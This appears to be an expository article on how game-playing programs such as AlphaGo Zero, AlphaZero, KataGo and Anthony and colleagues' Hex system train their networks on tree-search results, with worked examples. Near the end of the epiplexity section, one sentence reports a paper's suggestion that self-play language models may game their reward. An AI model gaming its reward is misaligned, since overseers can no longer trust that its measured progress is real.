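# Turning search into network weights: expert iteration, planner distillation and planning that leaves no trace

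## Two uses of an imagined future

In artificial intelligence, planning means using a model to work out the consequences of possible actions before taking one. A chess program plans when it follows lines of play several moves deep, and a robot controller plans when it predicts where each of a few movements would leave the robot. A program can use the result in two ways. It can act on the result and then discard it, in which case it must plan again when a similar choice comes up. It can also train on the result, which means that a learning algorithm adjusts the program's neural network until the network gives the same answer without planning. A single conclusion about an imagined future can in this way become a lasting tendency to act, even if that future never happens. This second use underlies AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, shogi and Go, and methods such as expert iteration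 and planner distillation.

### States, policies and weights

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from reward. The program, or *agent*, starts in some *state* (a board position, the angles of a robot's joints). It takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and arrives in a new state. *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) gives the standard formulation, in which the goal is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

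A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a state. A *model* predicts the next state and reward from a state and an action. For Go, the model can be the rules of the game, which are exact. For a robot or a video game, it is usually a neural network trained on past experience, and it is inaccurate for some states and actions.

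A neural network computes its output from its input using a large set of adjustable numbers, its *weights*, written θ. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, has a single network that takes a Go position s as input and outputs a pair (p, v) = f_θ(s), where p gives a probability for every move. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) defines v as an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. Chess has draws, so in AlphaZero v estimates the expected result instead (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

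A *training step* compares the network's output with a label, measures the mismatch as a single number, the loss, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. If the label is a set of action probabilities π and the network's output is p, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a), which is lowest when p equals π. The new weights persist until another training step changes them, unlike the intermediate numbers that a network computes on the way to an answer.

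### Monte Carlo tree search

Several of the best-known systems that learn from planning use Monte Carlo tree search, which the computer scientist Rémi Coulom named in 2006. The search builds a tree in the computer's memory. Its root is the current state, each branch is an action, and each further node is a state that the model predicts. In AlphaGo Zero every branch carries four numbers: the probability P that the network gave the move (the *policy prior*), the visit count N, the total value W of everything found beyond the branch, and the mean Q = W/N. The search consists of many *simulations*, each of which traces one imagined line of play:

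1. Select. Starting at the root, the algorithm repeatedly takes the branch with the highest score, which is the mean value Q plus a bonus for moves with a high prior and few visits so far.
2. Expand. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, it adds that position's moves as new branches.
3. Evaluate. The network estimates the value of the new position. Older programs played the game out quickly to the end at this point; AlphaGo Zero does not.
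4. Back up. The algorithm returns along the path it took, adds one to each visit count and updates each mean with the new estimate.

*Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search with neural networks, lists the same four phases and adds that expansion and evaluation partly merge in AlphaZero. They merge because one call to the network supplies both the value of the new position and the priors for its moves.

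In its training games, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then converted the visit counts at the root into probabilities, π(a) ∝ N(a)^(1/τ). When the temperature τ is 1, each move's probability is its share of the visits; as τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move. Visit counts are a sensible summary of the search because a branch keeps collecting visits only while its mean value compares well with the alternatives, so one lucky evaluation adds few visits. π usually picks much stronger moves than the network's own p, and training the network to match π can close that gap.

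### An agent at a fork

An invented example shows what closing the gap changes. An agent reaches a fork in a maze, where the left branch ends at a reward of 0.2 and the right at 0.9. Its model of the maze is exact, but its policy network is still poorly trained and gives left a probability of 0.7 and right 0.3. The agent runs fifteen simulations before it moves, using AlphaGo Zero's selection rule (the constant that scales the bonus is 1, an unvisited branch has value 0, and ties go to the higher prior). The first three simulations go left because left has the higher prior. The fourth goes right and reaches the reward of 0.9, and the remaining eleven also go right. The visit counts of 3 and 12 give search probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the agent takes the more visited branch, the right.

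Suppose two such agents are identical up to this point. The search-only agent deletes the tree and keeps nothing from the search. The distilling agent stores the search probabilities as a label for this fork, called a *search target*, and trains its policy on them. Each training step changes the two scores behind the network's probabilities in proportion to π − p, which starts at +0.5 for right and −0.5 for left. With a step size of 1, the probability of left falls from 0.70 to 0.46 after the first step, 0.34 after the second and 0.28 after the third, and further steps bring it close to 0.2. The table compares the two agents after this training.

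| Situation | Search-only agent | Distilling agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same fork, no new search | right 30% of the time; mean reward 0.41 | right 80% of the time; mean reward 0.76 |
| Similar fork, no new search | right 30% of the time | right 57% of the time |
| Same fork, rewards swapped, no new search | right 30% of the time; mean reward 0.69 | right 80% of the time; mean reward 0.34 |
| Same fork, rewards swapped, 15 new simulations | left, with 14 of 15 visits | left, with 9 of 15 visits |

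The next time it reaches the same fork, the search-only agent must run another fifteen simulations to do well. The distilling agent does nearly as well with one pass through its network.

The similar fork illustrates generalization. The network uses the same weights for every state, so training at one fork also changes its output at others. The 57% assumes a simple linear network, the same initial lean to the left, and a second fork that shares half of the first one's input features. Under these assumptions, the preference at the second fork, measured in log-odds, shifts half as far as at the first. No search examined the second fork, so the shift helps the agent if right is the better branch there and hurts it if right is the worse one.

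Swapping the rewards exposes a different weakness. The search-only agent scores 0.69 by luck, because its untrained preference for the left happens to point at the new prize. The distilling agent scores 0.34 because its learned policy stores only the decision to go right, not the 0.9 that decision was based on, so changing that number doesn't change its behaviour. Psychologists similarly change a reward after learning to tell habits from deliberate choices in animals. If the map shows the swap, a new search corrects both agents. But the distilled prior slows the correction, because the first six of the fifteen simulations go right. An agent limited to six simulations would never have tried the left branch.

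### Amortization

The distilling agent runs a search once and reuses the result many times. This is called *amortization*, a word that generally means spreading out a cost. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, traces its technical sense to research on variational inference, a way of estimating the hidden causes of data by solving an optimization problem, and adds that reinforcement learning had long done the same thing without using the name.

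Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) gave an early statement of this idea in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*. They wanted to explain how human perception can often look like good probabilistic inference, which takes a lot of computation, when people recognize a word or a face within a few hundred milliseconds. They proposed that people and robots can do part of the computation beforehand because they face many similar inference problems.

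Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, illustrated the idea with a blotchy picture of a dalmatian, which most people struggle to make out at first but recognize at once afterwards. They called an inference algorithm "memoryless" if it starts from nothing each time, and looked for evidence that people instead reuse earlier inferences. They asked 146 participants to judge how likely various officers in a military hierarchy were to defect. One of the harder questions contained an easier one as a part. Participants' answers to the easier question predicted their answers to the harder one only when the easier one came first (a correlation of 0.28). In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster if they had already seen the easier one. The correlation is weak, but its dependence on the order of the questions is what we would expect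 if people reuse earlier inferences.

Amos gives the general form as a family of problems y*(x) = argmin f(y; x), in which each context x has its own best y. An ordinary solver works on each x separately, while an amortized method trains a network ŷ_θ(x) to predict the solution directly. In control, x is the state, y is the action and f is the negative of the expected return, so a trained policy is an amortized solution. In one of Amos's examples, a network that encodes images of handwritten digits solves a batch of 1,024 problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality takes 8 seconds.

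Amos also distinguishes fully amortized models, which don't use f after training, from semi-amortized models, which do. The distilling agent's policy without search is fully amortized, so it cannot respond to the swapped rewards. When the same agent runs a new search from its trained prior, it fits the description of a semi-amortized model, and it recovers.

Writers on language models use "amortization" more loosely. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats a short correct answer from a well-trained model as amortized inference, because the compute-heavy deliberation took place in training, and long reasoning at every query as un-amortized. The paper notes that the strict Bayesian sense is narrower and refers to training a network to approximate a posterior (the distribution over hidden causes given the data) that is too hard to compute exactly. Training a policy on search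 results is amortization in the looser sense.

### Decision-time and background planning

Reinforcement learning has its own terms for the two uses of a model, which *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) credits to Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook. As Alver and Precup define them, *decision-time planning* computes one action for the current state. The agent typically rolls the model forward from that state to get local value estimates and, in most cases, discards them once it has acted. *Background planning* uses simulated experience to keep improving a stored value function, often for states far from the present one, and the agent acts by looking up what it has stored. The classic example is Dyna, which Sutton published in 1991. Background planning is a form of amortization because, as Gao, Parr and Konidaris point out in *AMBI* (2026), it spreads its computation over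 many decisions.

Decision-time planning adapts immediately when the goal changes, but according to the *Roadmap* it is exposed to the model's errors anew at every step. Background planning needs less experience than model-free learning, but Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) observe in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* that its policies can be just as brittle as model-free ones in situations unlike those in training.

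The two terms describe when a search runs and what prompts it, not what happens to its output afterwards, so they don't distinguish planning that leaves no trace from planning that lasts. At the fork, both agents plan at decision time in exactly the same way, but only one of them changes.

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives MuZero, a DeepMind system that searches through a learned model, as an example of decision-time planning because it runs a tree search at every step. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) classifies expert iteration and AlphaGo Zero as decision-time planning too. Yet all of these systems also train on the results of their searches. Hamrick and colleagues describe how MuZero stores each search's action probabilities and value estimate with the observation, action and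 reward, and uses them to build labels in later training steps. They call methods that distil a decision-time planner into a policy hybrids. The name is accurate, but it means that the two original terms no longer divide the methods into separate groups.

AMBI, the system that Gao and colleagues built for simulated bodies and robot arms, is an exception in the opposite direction. At every decision it copies its policy and value networks and trains the copies on imagined experience that starts from the current state. With the published settings, one decision takes 8 rounds, each with 128 imagined sequences of three steps, 16 updates to the value network and 4 to the policy. The agent then acts using the trained policy copy, and at the next decision it starts again with fresh copies. So even when a system trains network weights by gradient descent, the changes last only if the program keeps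 those weights.

AMBI's planning does leave one indirect trace in the permanent networks. The refined copies choose the agent's actions, and the permanent networks learn from the real experience that results. Search influences learning in this way in any agent that acts on a search and then learns from the outcome, even one that never trains directly on search results.

### How long a result lasts

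A more useful question than when a search runs is how long each of its products goes on affecting behaviour. Four durations cover the cases:

- One decision. The result helps to choose the current action and then disappears, like AMBI's copied networks or the search-only agent's tree.
- One game. The result carries over from move to move and ends with the game. When AlphaGo Zero plays a move, it keeps the part of the tree below that move, with all its statistics, as the start of the next search, and discards the rest.
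- One problem. The program adapts its weights while it works on a single hard problem, for as long as that takes, and resets them before the next one.
- All later behaviour. A training step writes the result into weights that the program keeps, and the result then influences every state in which those weights matter, including states that no search has examined.

The results of one search can last for different lengths of time. In AlphaGo Zero, most of the tree is used for one decision, the subtree below the chosen move can be reused for several, and the search probabilities at the root become labels for training the network. These labels don't necessarily affect "all later behaviour", because later training can overwrite what the network learned from them. AlphaGo Zero trains only on positions from its latest 500,000 self-play games, so every label eventually leaves the training pool. After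 that, its influence lasts only to the extent that newer labels agree with it or training on them leaves the relevant weights unchanged.

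## Hex, Go and chess: learning from search when the rules are known

In 2017 two groups independently found ways to train a network on the results of searches that it guides itself. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero used this method for Go. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) used it for the smaller game of Hex and called it *expert iteration*. Board games suit the method because their rules are an exact model. Every position the search examines could arise in a real game, so its errors can only come from searching too little or from misjudging the positions where it stops.

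### The expert iteration loop

Expert iteration extends imitation learning, in which a network, the *apprentice*, trains to copy the decisions of an *expert*. Imitation normally needs an expert that already plays well, and copying alone gives the apprentice no way to get past it. Anthony and colleagues use a tree search as the expert and strengthen the search each time the apprentice improves. One round has four steps:

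1. Collect positions. The current apprentice plays against itself without searching, and the program samples positions from these games.
2. Search. The expert runs a full tree search from each sampled position, and the program stores a summary of the result as a label.
3. Imitate. A new apprentice trains on the pairs of positions and labels.
4. Strengthen the expert. In the next round, the search uses the new apprentice to steer its simulations towards promising moves, and in some versions also to estimate how good a position is.

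Search examines one position closely and can find a strong line of play that the apprentice network would never have chosen. The apprentice extends that finding to positions that no search has visited, and it runs fast enough for the next search to call it thousands of times. The gain from each round depends on how much better the search plays than the apprentice that guides it, and on how much of that advantage the next apprentice learns. A round gains nothing if the search finds no better moves than the apprentice's own, and any improvement it does find is lost when the search tree is discarded if the new network can't fit the labels.

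Anthony and colleagues compare the loop to how people get better at a game. Studying positions at length improves a player's intuition, which then guides later study toward more interesting moves.

In the basic version, the program discards the previous round's labels and trains the new apprentice from random weights. A discovery carries over to the next round only because the old apprentice guides the search that produces the new labels. The expert has to find it again every round, though with better guidance each time. An "online" version keeps the labels from earlier rounds and has the expert produce fewer new ones, so the apprentice improves in smaller, more frequent steps. In Hex, the online version learned substantially faster than the basic one.

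### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect a different pair of opposite sides with an unbroken chain. Draws are impossible, because one player's chain blocks the other's. Anthony and colleagues used a 9 × 9 board. Their first expert was plain Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. It judged each new position by playing random moves until the game ended.

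Anthony and colleagues first tested what the apprentice should copy. An earlier project had trained networks to play Atari games using only the move that a search chose, and the networks fell well short of the search even with 800,000 examples. Anthony and colleagues trained one network this way, on only the search's most visited move, and another on the share of visits that each move received. Both used the same initial set of 100,000 searched positions. They predicted the search's chosen move about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% for the network trained on chosen moves and 47.7% for the one trained on visit shares. But the network trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 points stronger on the Elo rating scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games.

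Since both networks make about as many errors, the errors must differ in severity. If the search gives 4,800 of its 10,000 visits to one move and 4,700 to another, a chosen-move label penalizes the network as heavily for preferring the runner-up as for preferring a blunder. A visit-count label gives the two moves nearly the same probability, so confusing them brings only a small penalty and training concentrates on positions where the choice matters. Visit counts also help in expert iteration because later searches will use the network's probabilities for every move, including those that the current search rejected.

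Anthony and colleagues added three more batches of 100,000 positions, sampled from the apprentice's own games, which made the visit-count network another 120 Elo points stronger. Choosing each move with one pass through the network and no search, the apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it was trained to imitate. That is 54%, too close to half to show that the apprentice was better, but on this small board it played about as well as the search.

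Using the apprentice to guide the search produced a much larger gain. The new search adds a bonus of 100·π̂(a|s)/(n + 1) to each move's score, where π̂ is the apprentice's probability for the move and n is the number of visits so far. The bonus dominates at first and shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search can correct the apprentice's mistakes. This guided search won 97% of games against the plain search. Running the network halved the search's speed, but this mattered little by comparison, because the plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original.

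These tests cover single steps of the loop. Anthony and colleagues tested the whole loop by comparing it with REINFORCE, a standard method that plays games without search and makes the winner's moves more likely. Both methods started from the same trained network. Expert iteration learned stronger policies faster, and its five training runs varied little. Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that a search considers several replies to each move it recommends, so its plans don't become too specialized against the current opponent.

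In a longer run they also trained the network to estimate the value of positions, which improved the expert and soon the apprentice. Later apprentices, playing without search, comfortably beat earlier experts that searched with thousands of simulations.

The final test was against MoHex, a program with hand-written rules for discarding provably bad moves. Versions of MoHex had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. With 10,000 simulations per move, expert iteration won 75.3% of games when MoHex had the same number and 59.3% when MoHex had 100,000. It also won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and could use its endgame solver. The opponent was MoHex 1.0, although an early draft of the paper incorrectly said 2.0. Version 2.0 is about 250 Elo points stronger on an 11 × 11 board, so Anthony and colleagues conclude that their program is competitive with the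 best Hex programs but leave open whether it beats them.

### AlphaGo Zero's search and its labels

AlphaGo Zero runs the same kind of loop with about 100,000 times as much training computation, by Anthony and colleagues' estimate. It takes its positions from games in which both sides search before every move, so each search both picks a move and supplies a label. Within the tree, the search always follows the move a with the highest value of

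Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where Q, P and N are again the mean value, the policy prior and the visit count, and the constant c scales the exploration bonus after the plus sign. While a move remains unvisited, its bonus grows with the square root of the visits to its rivals, so the search eventually tries it unless its prior is very low. Each visit then shrinks the bonus, and after many visits the mean value decides.

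If the network gives a good move a very low prior, the search may never try it. The label then gives that move no probability, and training on the label keeps the prior low. To prevent this, AlphaGo Zero replaces a quarter of the prior at the root with random noise during its training games. The search in Hex tries every move at the root at least once, so its apprentice never rules out a move completely.

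For each position s, the program stores the search probabilities π and the result of the game z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. AlphaZero, which also has to handle draws, scores them as 0. The network's outputs p and v then train on the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The squared error pulls the value estimate towards the result of the game, and the cross-entropy pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search. The last term penalizes large weights to limit overfitting. Its c is not the same constant as the c in the search formula.

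Search improves on the raw network partly because it averages. A network's value estimates contain errors, and Silver and colleagues argue that these tend to cancel when a search averages over many positions. The alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs assumes that each side picks its best move at every step, so a single large error can reach the root. But averaging only helps if the estimates are roughly right. Trudeau and Bowling (2023) point out in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* that concentrating visits on the moves with the highest estimated values improves the policy only if those estimates are accurate enough.

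This makes the value target very important. AlphaGo Zero uses the actual result of the game as its target, rather than the value that the search computed at the root. The rules determine the result, so the target involves no bootstrapping and the network's mistakes can't feed directly back into it. But results are scarce and noisy. A game of 200 moves produces 200 sets of search probabilities but only one result, which becomes the value label for every position, including winning positions from which the player went on to lose. According to Trudeau and Bowling, this scarcity slows AlphaZero's learning. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues lacked the compute to play enough games between experts, so they used the results of games between apprentices, which take less compute.

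The improved network then guides new games. In AlphaGo Zero, it must first win more than 55% of 400 test games against the best network so far. AlphaZero drops this test and continually updates a single network, so a training step can immediately influence later searches.

### One update in numbers

In an invented position with three legal moves, the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A search of 100 simulations visits them 20, 70 and 10 times. As in the maze example, a training step on the resulting label with a step size of 1 changes each move's score by π − p.

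| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's prior p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Visits in the search | 20 | 70 | 10 |
| Search target π | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Push on the score, π − p | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0 |
| Probability after one step | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| Probability after two steps | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

One step is enough to make B the network's first choice. C receives no push, because the search gave it the same share the network had predicted, but its probability still rises slightly because the three probabilities must add up to 1. The cross-entropy falls from 1.18 to 0.92; its minimum is 0.80, when p equals π. With a chosen-move label of 0, 1 and 0, the pushes would have been −0.6, +0.7 and −0.1, and C's probability would have fallen too.

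The value output gets a separate push of 2(z − v). If the network estimated v = 0.1 and the player went on to win (z = 1), the push is +1.8. If the same player blundered 50 moves later and lost (z = −1), it is −2.2, even though nothing was wrong with the position. This signal is reliable only when averaged over many games.

In AlphaGo Zero the effect of a single label is far smaller, because each training step averages over 2,048 positions.

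In the example, A's high prior also still raises its visit count. During a search, the selection formula keeps the total scores of the moves roughly level, because whichever move is ahead gets the next visit and loses some of its bonus. After 100 visits, with the exploration constant set to 1, the bonuses are about 0.29 for A, 0.04 for B and 0.09 for C. For the totals to be level, the mean values must be about 0.26, 0.50 and 0.45, or any other three numbers with the same differences. So the search found C almost as good as B and much better than A, yet the label gives C half the probability of A.

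A label is therefore a compromise between the network's earlier preference and what the search found. Repeated rounds of search and training correct this. If the network learned this label exactly and the search ran again with the same mean values, the visits would be about 5, 88 and 7, and C would overtake A. The network needs several rounds to learn what the mean values of the first search already showed.

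### What remains of a search

Nearly every one of the 1,600 simulations in an AlphaGo Zero training search adds a position to the tree. The training record keeps very little of this:

- the position at the root
- one probability for each possible move there, 362 in Go counting the pass
- the result of the game, which the search did not produce

Anthony and colleagues also note that a vector of well under a kilobyte can summarize a plan. The program deletes the rest of the search by the end of the game. This includes the mean values, which in the example showed that C was nearly as good as B, and every refutation, meaning a reply by the opponent that makes a tempting move fail. If A dropped from 0.6 to 0.2 because it loses a group of stones five moves later, the label records the drop but not the loss of the stones. The network may come to represent the threat, since that would help it predict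 such drops in many positions, but it isn't directly trained to do so.

This affects rejected moves most. When the program rejects A and plays B, the game continues from B, so the position in which the opponent refutes A gets no label. The value estimate that made A look attractive may stay wrong, and a later search in a similar position would then have to find the refutation again.

Some programs learn from more of the search tree. Meep, an earlier chess program that Silver and colleagues describe, used a method called TreeStrap to adjust its evaluation at every node of an alpha-beta search, and it won 13 of 15 games against international masters. Trudeau and Bowling's Go-Exploit is closer to AlphaZero. In one version, new training games can start from positions that appeared only inside earlier searches, so positions reached by moves the program considered but rejected can be played out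 and labelled. Go-Exploit learned more than standard AlphaZero from the same amount of training in both Connect Four and 9 × 9 Go. The discarded positions may not account for all of the gain, because games that start midway are shorter and so also provide more results to learn from. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero record every search they make in a training game, whereas KataGo, a later Go program, records only some.

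A network can also quickly lose preferences it learned from search. AlphaGo Zero's preferred *joseki*, or standard corner sequences, changed repeatedly during three days of training. After 10 hours it favoured a weak corner move. After 47 hours it most often chose an opening that is also common among professionals, and it later dropped that for a variation of its own. Each preference came from the program's own searches, and stronger searches replaced it. Silver and colleagues were more surprised that the program mastered *ladders* so late. These are long capturing sequences that can cross the whole board, and human beginners learn them early.

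"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" also compared search with human players as a source of labels. A network with the same architecture, trained on human experts' moves, predicted 54.3% of professional moves correctly, while AlphaGo Zero's network predicted 49.0%. But AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within 24 hours of starting from random weights, so it was not simply getting better at playing like people. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

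### Match play with frozen weights

AlphaZero used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, trained a separate network for each, and ran 800 simulations per move in training. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. In 100-game matches at one minute per move, it won 28 games and drew 72 against Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi champion program Elmo, and won 60 and lost 40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

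The program's weights are frozen during these matches and it plays the most visited move, so nothing from its searches outlasts the game. AlphaZero's eight losses to Elmo did not change its later play. Once deployed, a program that learned almost everything from search is a search-only agent like the one at the fork in the maze, but with a far better prior.

Silver and colleagues measured how much this temporary search still adds. They entered the larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, in a tournament twice, once with five seconds of search per move and once without search, playing the network's most probable move.

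| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online) | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion Fan Hui) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, bare network | 3,055 |

The bare network, which chooses a move in one pass, comes within 100 points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. It is 2,130 points below the same network with search. A lead of 200 points on this scale means about a 75% chance of winning, so if the formula holds over such a wide gap, the bare network would win roughly one game in 200,000 against the version with search. *truth from zero* (2017), a blog post by complexity theorists, puts the full program more than 1,500 points above the best human players. If the ratings are comparable, the bare network is some 600 points below those players, and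 AlphaGo Zero is superhuman only when it searches.

The Hex apprentice caught up with its teacher, but AlphaGo Zero's network alone remained much weaker than the network with search. The Hex teacher was a plain search with random playouts on an 81-cell board, and it didn't improve while the apprentice learned from it. AlphaGo Zero's teacher contains the network itself, so it improves whenever the network does. The tournament also gave the program five seconds per move, about twelve times as long as the searches that had produced its training labels. Some of what search contributes in Go may also be hard to store in any network of this size, because the outcome of a long fight can depend on the exact position of a single stone. The tournament result does not show how much each of these factors contributes to the gap.

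### Where the knowledge comes from

AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and the symmetries of the board, yet Google DeepMind (2017) announced that the program had discovered new knowledge about the game. But the rules of a board game already determine the best move in every position. A short program can find that move by *minimax*, which follows every line of play to the end and assumes that both sides always choose their best move. It is therefore unclear what is left for the network to learn.

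Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that the rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes while AlphaZero's networks have tens of millions of parameters, and ask where the information in the networks came from. The standard theories of information make this harder to explain. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A short program, consisting of the rules, the training algorithm and a random seed, can produce AlphaZero's weights, so by this measure they contain almost no information, however long the training takes. Similarly, in Shannon's theory, a deterministic calculation can't increase the information in its input.

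They answer that both theories assume an observer with unlimited computation. The rules and the best strategy are practically the same thing for such an observer, but very different for anyone else. Chess has about 10⁴⁷ positions, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). Visiting each one once would take about 4 × 10³⁴ years at the 80,000 positions per second that AlphaZero examined in its matches.

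Finzi and colleagues therefore define information relative to a time limit T. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to some data X within that limit, they pick the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first part is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program's predictions. The length of the best program is called the *epiplexity* of the data, and it measures the structure that an observer with this much computation can extract. The remaining bits measure what looks random to that observer. A simple repeating pattern has low epiplexity because a tiny program captures it. The output of a good random-number generator also has low epiplexity, because no fast program can find structure in it.

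By this definition, deterministic computation can create information. Finzi and colleagues tested this on rows of 64 cells that change step by step, under a rule that sets each cell's next state from its own current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language-model networks to predict the row 48 steps later. The networks soon predicted one rule's patterns perfectly and never learned to predict another's. On a third, rule 54, they kept improving slowly, which indicates high epiplexity. The three rules are equally short and take equally long to run, so running a simple process for a long time does not guarantee that it will produce anything to learn.

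A second experiment with rule 54 is closer to the case of chess. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others could write out intermediate rows first. With little computation, direct prediction worked better, and the networks that used it absorbed more structure as computation increased. Above a certain amount of computation, writing out the rows suddenly worked better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the networks that wrote out rows had probably found the simple rule and were applying it repeatedly. An observer with enough computation to run this short program no longer needs the long list of regularities it would otherwise use.

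A short minimax program could in principle play chess perfectly, but it would take far too much computation to run. A trained network is a much longer program that gives a good answer quickly. AlphaZero's search falls between the two. It uses the rules and a moderate amount of computation to improve on the network's answer, and training then moves part of the improvement into the weights. Finzi and colleagues argue that the knowledge in the weights comes from the computation spent on millions of self-play games, and that it is information only for an observer who could not redo the calculation. They argue this for AlphaZero by analogy and do not measure the epiplexity of its games. Their chess experiments use records of human games.

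Those experiments show that the amount of structure learned also depends on the task. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on the same games in two formats, with the final board placed either after or before the list of moves. Predicting the moves from the final board is harder than the routine task of working out the board from the moves, and it led to higher epiplexity. After further training, the networks that had learned the harder task did about as well as the others on chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. A follow-up, *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026), also finds that higher epiplexity goes with better performance on unfamiliar tasks, across several kinds of data. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity measures how much structure a network has absorbed, not whether that structure is useful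 for a given purpose.

Self-play also doesn't add structure at a steady rate. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) tracks language models that write and then solve their own problems. Over nine rounds, the epiplexity of the problems rose and fell without following the trend in the rewards. The paper suggests that when rewards shift between the problem-setter and the solver while epiplexity stays flat, the models are gaming the reward. Models have less room to do this in board games, because the rules alone decide who has won.

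## KataGo: which search results are learned and which are thrown away

AlphaGo Zero makes a training label from every search in its self-play games. KataGo, an open-source Go program, does so for only about a quarter of its searches, and it edits the visit counts before training on them. Its developer, David Wu, introduced both changes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) to reduce the computation needed for training. With these and several other improvements, KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after about 1.4 GPU-years of training, compared with about 74 for ELF.

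### Quick searches and full searches

The network's policy output needs long searches during self-play, but on a fixed computing budget, longer searches mean fewer games for training the value output. A short search rarely departs far from the network's prior, so the policy output learns little from it. The value output gets only one result per game, so it benefits from more games even if the moves are slightly weaker.

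Wu's answer is *playout cap randomization* ("playout" is his word for a simulation). On each turn, KataGo runs a full search with probability 0.25 and a quick search otherwise. In the main training run, a full search started at 600 playouts and a quick one at 100. After two days, these rose to 1,000 and 200. KataGo adds exploration noise to full searches and records them for training. It does neither for quick searches, because they serve only to choose a good move.

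At the initial settings, KataGo uses an average of 225 playouts per turn. With the same computation, it plays about 2.7 times as many games as a program that uses 600 playouts on every turn, and still collects two-thirds as many policy labels.

The quick searches still affect what the network learns. They choose three-quarters of the moves, so they help determine which positions arise and who wins. KataGo discards their visit counts, but the game's result becomes the value label for every recorded position in that game.

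Wu measured the gain by removing one technique at a time from training runs of about two days. The complete program reached an Elo rating of 1,329. The version with a fixed number of playouts per turn reached 1,242, and took 1.37 times as long as the complete program to reach that rating.

### Forced playouts and pruned labels

KataGo adds the same kind of noise at the root as AlphaGo Zero, but in informal tests Wu noticed that this often wasn't enough. A good move could look bad at its first evaluation, and the search would then never return to it. KataGo therefore guarantees each root move that has received any playouts a minimum of

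n_forced = √(k · P · N)

where P is the move's prior including noise, N is the number of playouts so far and k = 2. Because of the square root, forced playouts take up a shrinking share of a longer search.

Most moves that the noise promotes are bad, and a label made from the raw visit counts would teach the network to play them. *Policy target pruning* prevents this. After the search, KataGo takes the selection score of the most visited move as a threshold. It then subtracts up to n_forced playouts from every other move. Each subtraction raises that move's score, because fewer visits mean a larger exploration bonus, so KataGo stops before the score reaches the threshold. Finally, it drops any move left with a single playout.

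Suppose a search has 600 playouts, the threshold is 0.53 and noise has given a move a prior of 0.02. KataGo forces about five playouts on that move. If they average −0.4, the move's score would be only 0.14 even with no visits. The ordinary formula would never have chosen it, so pruning deletes all five playouts. If they average 0.45, the move's score after five playouts is 0.54, which is above the threshold. The ordinary formula would choose the move anyway, so the playouts stay in the label.

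Removing forced playouts and pruning together lowered the final rating to 1,276, and training took 1.25 times as long to reach that level. Wu concludes more generally that the distribution of playouts that makes a search work well need not be the one a network should learn. He adds that some changes to the selection formula made KataGo stronger in matches but disrupted its training, because they changed the labels as well as the search.

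### Exploration learned by imitation

Pruning removes only the forced visits. The ordinary selection formula also explores, favoring moves that are uncertain as well as moves that look good. In *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) argue that a network trained to match visit counts will learn both tendencies. They wanted to extract readable strategies from policies for many board games, and did not want those strategies to include moves tried only for exploration.

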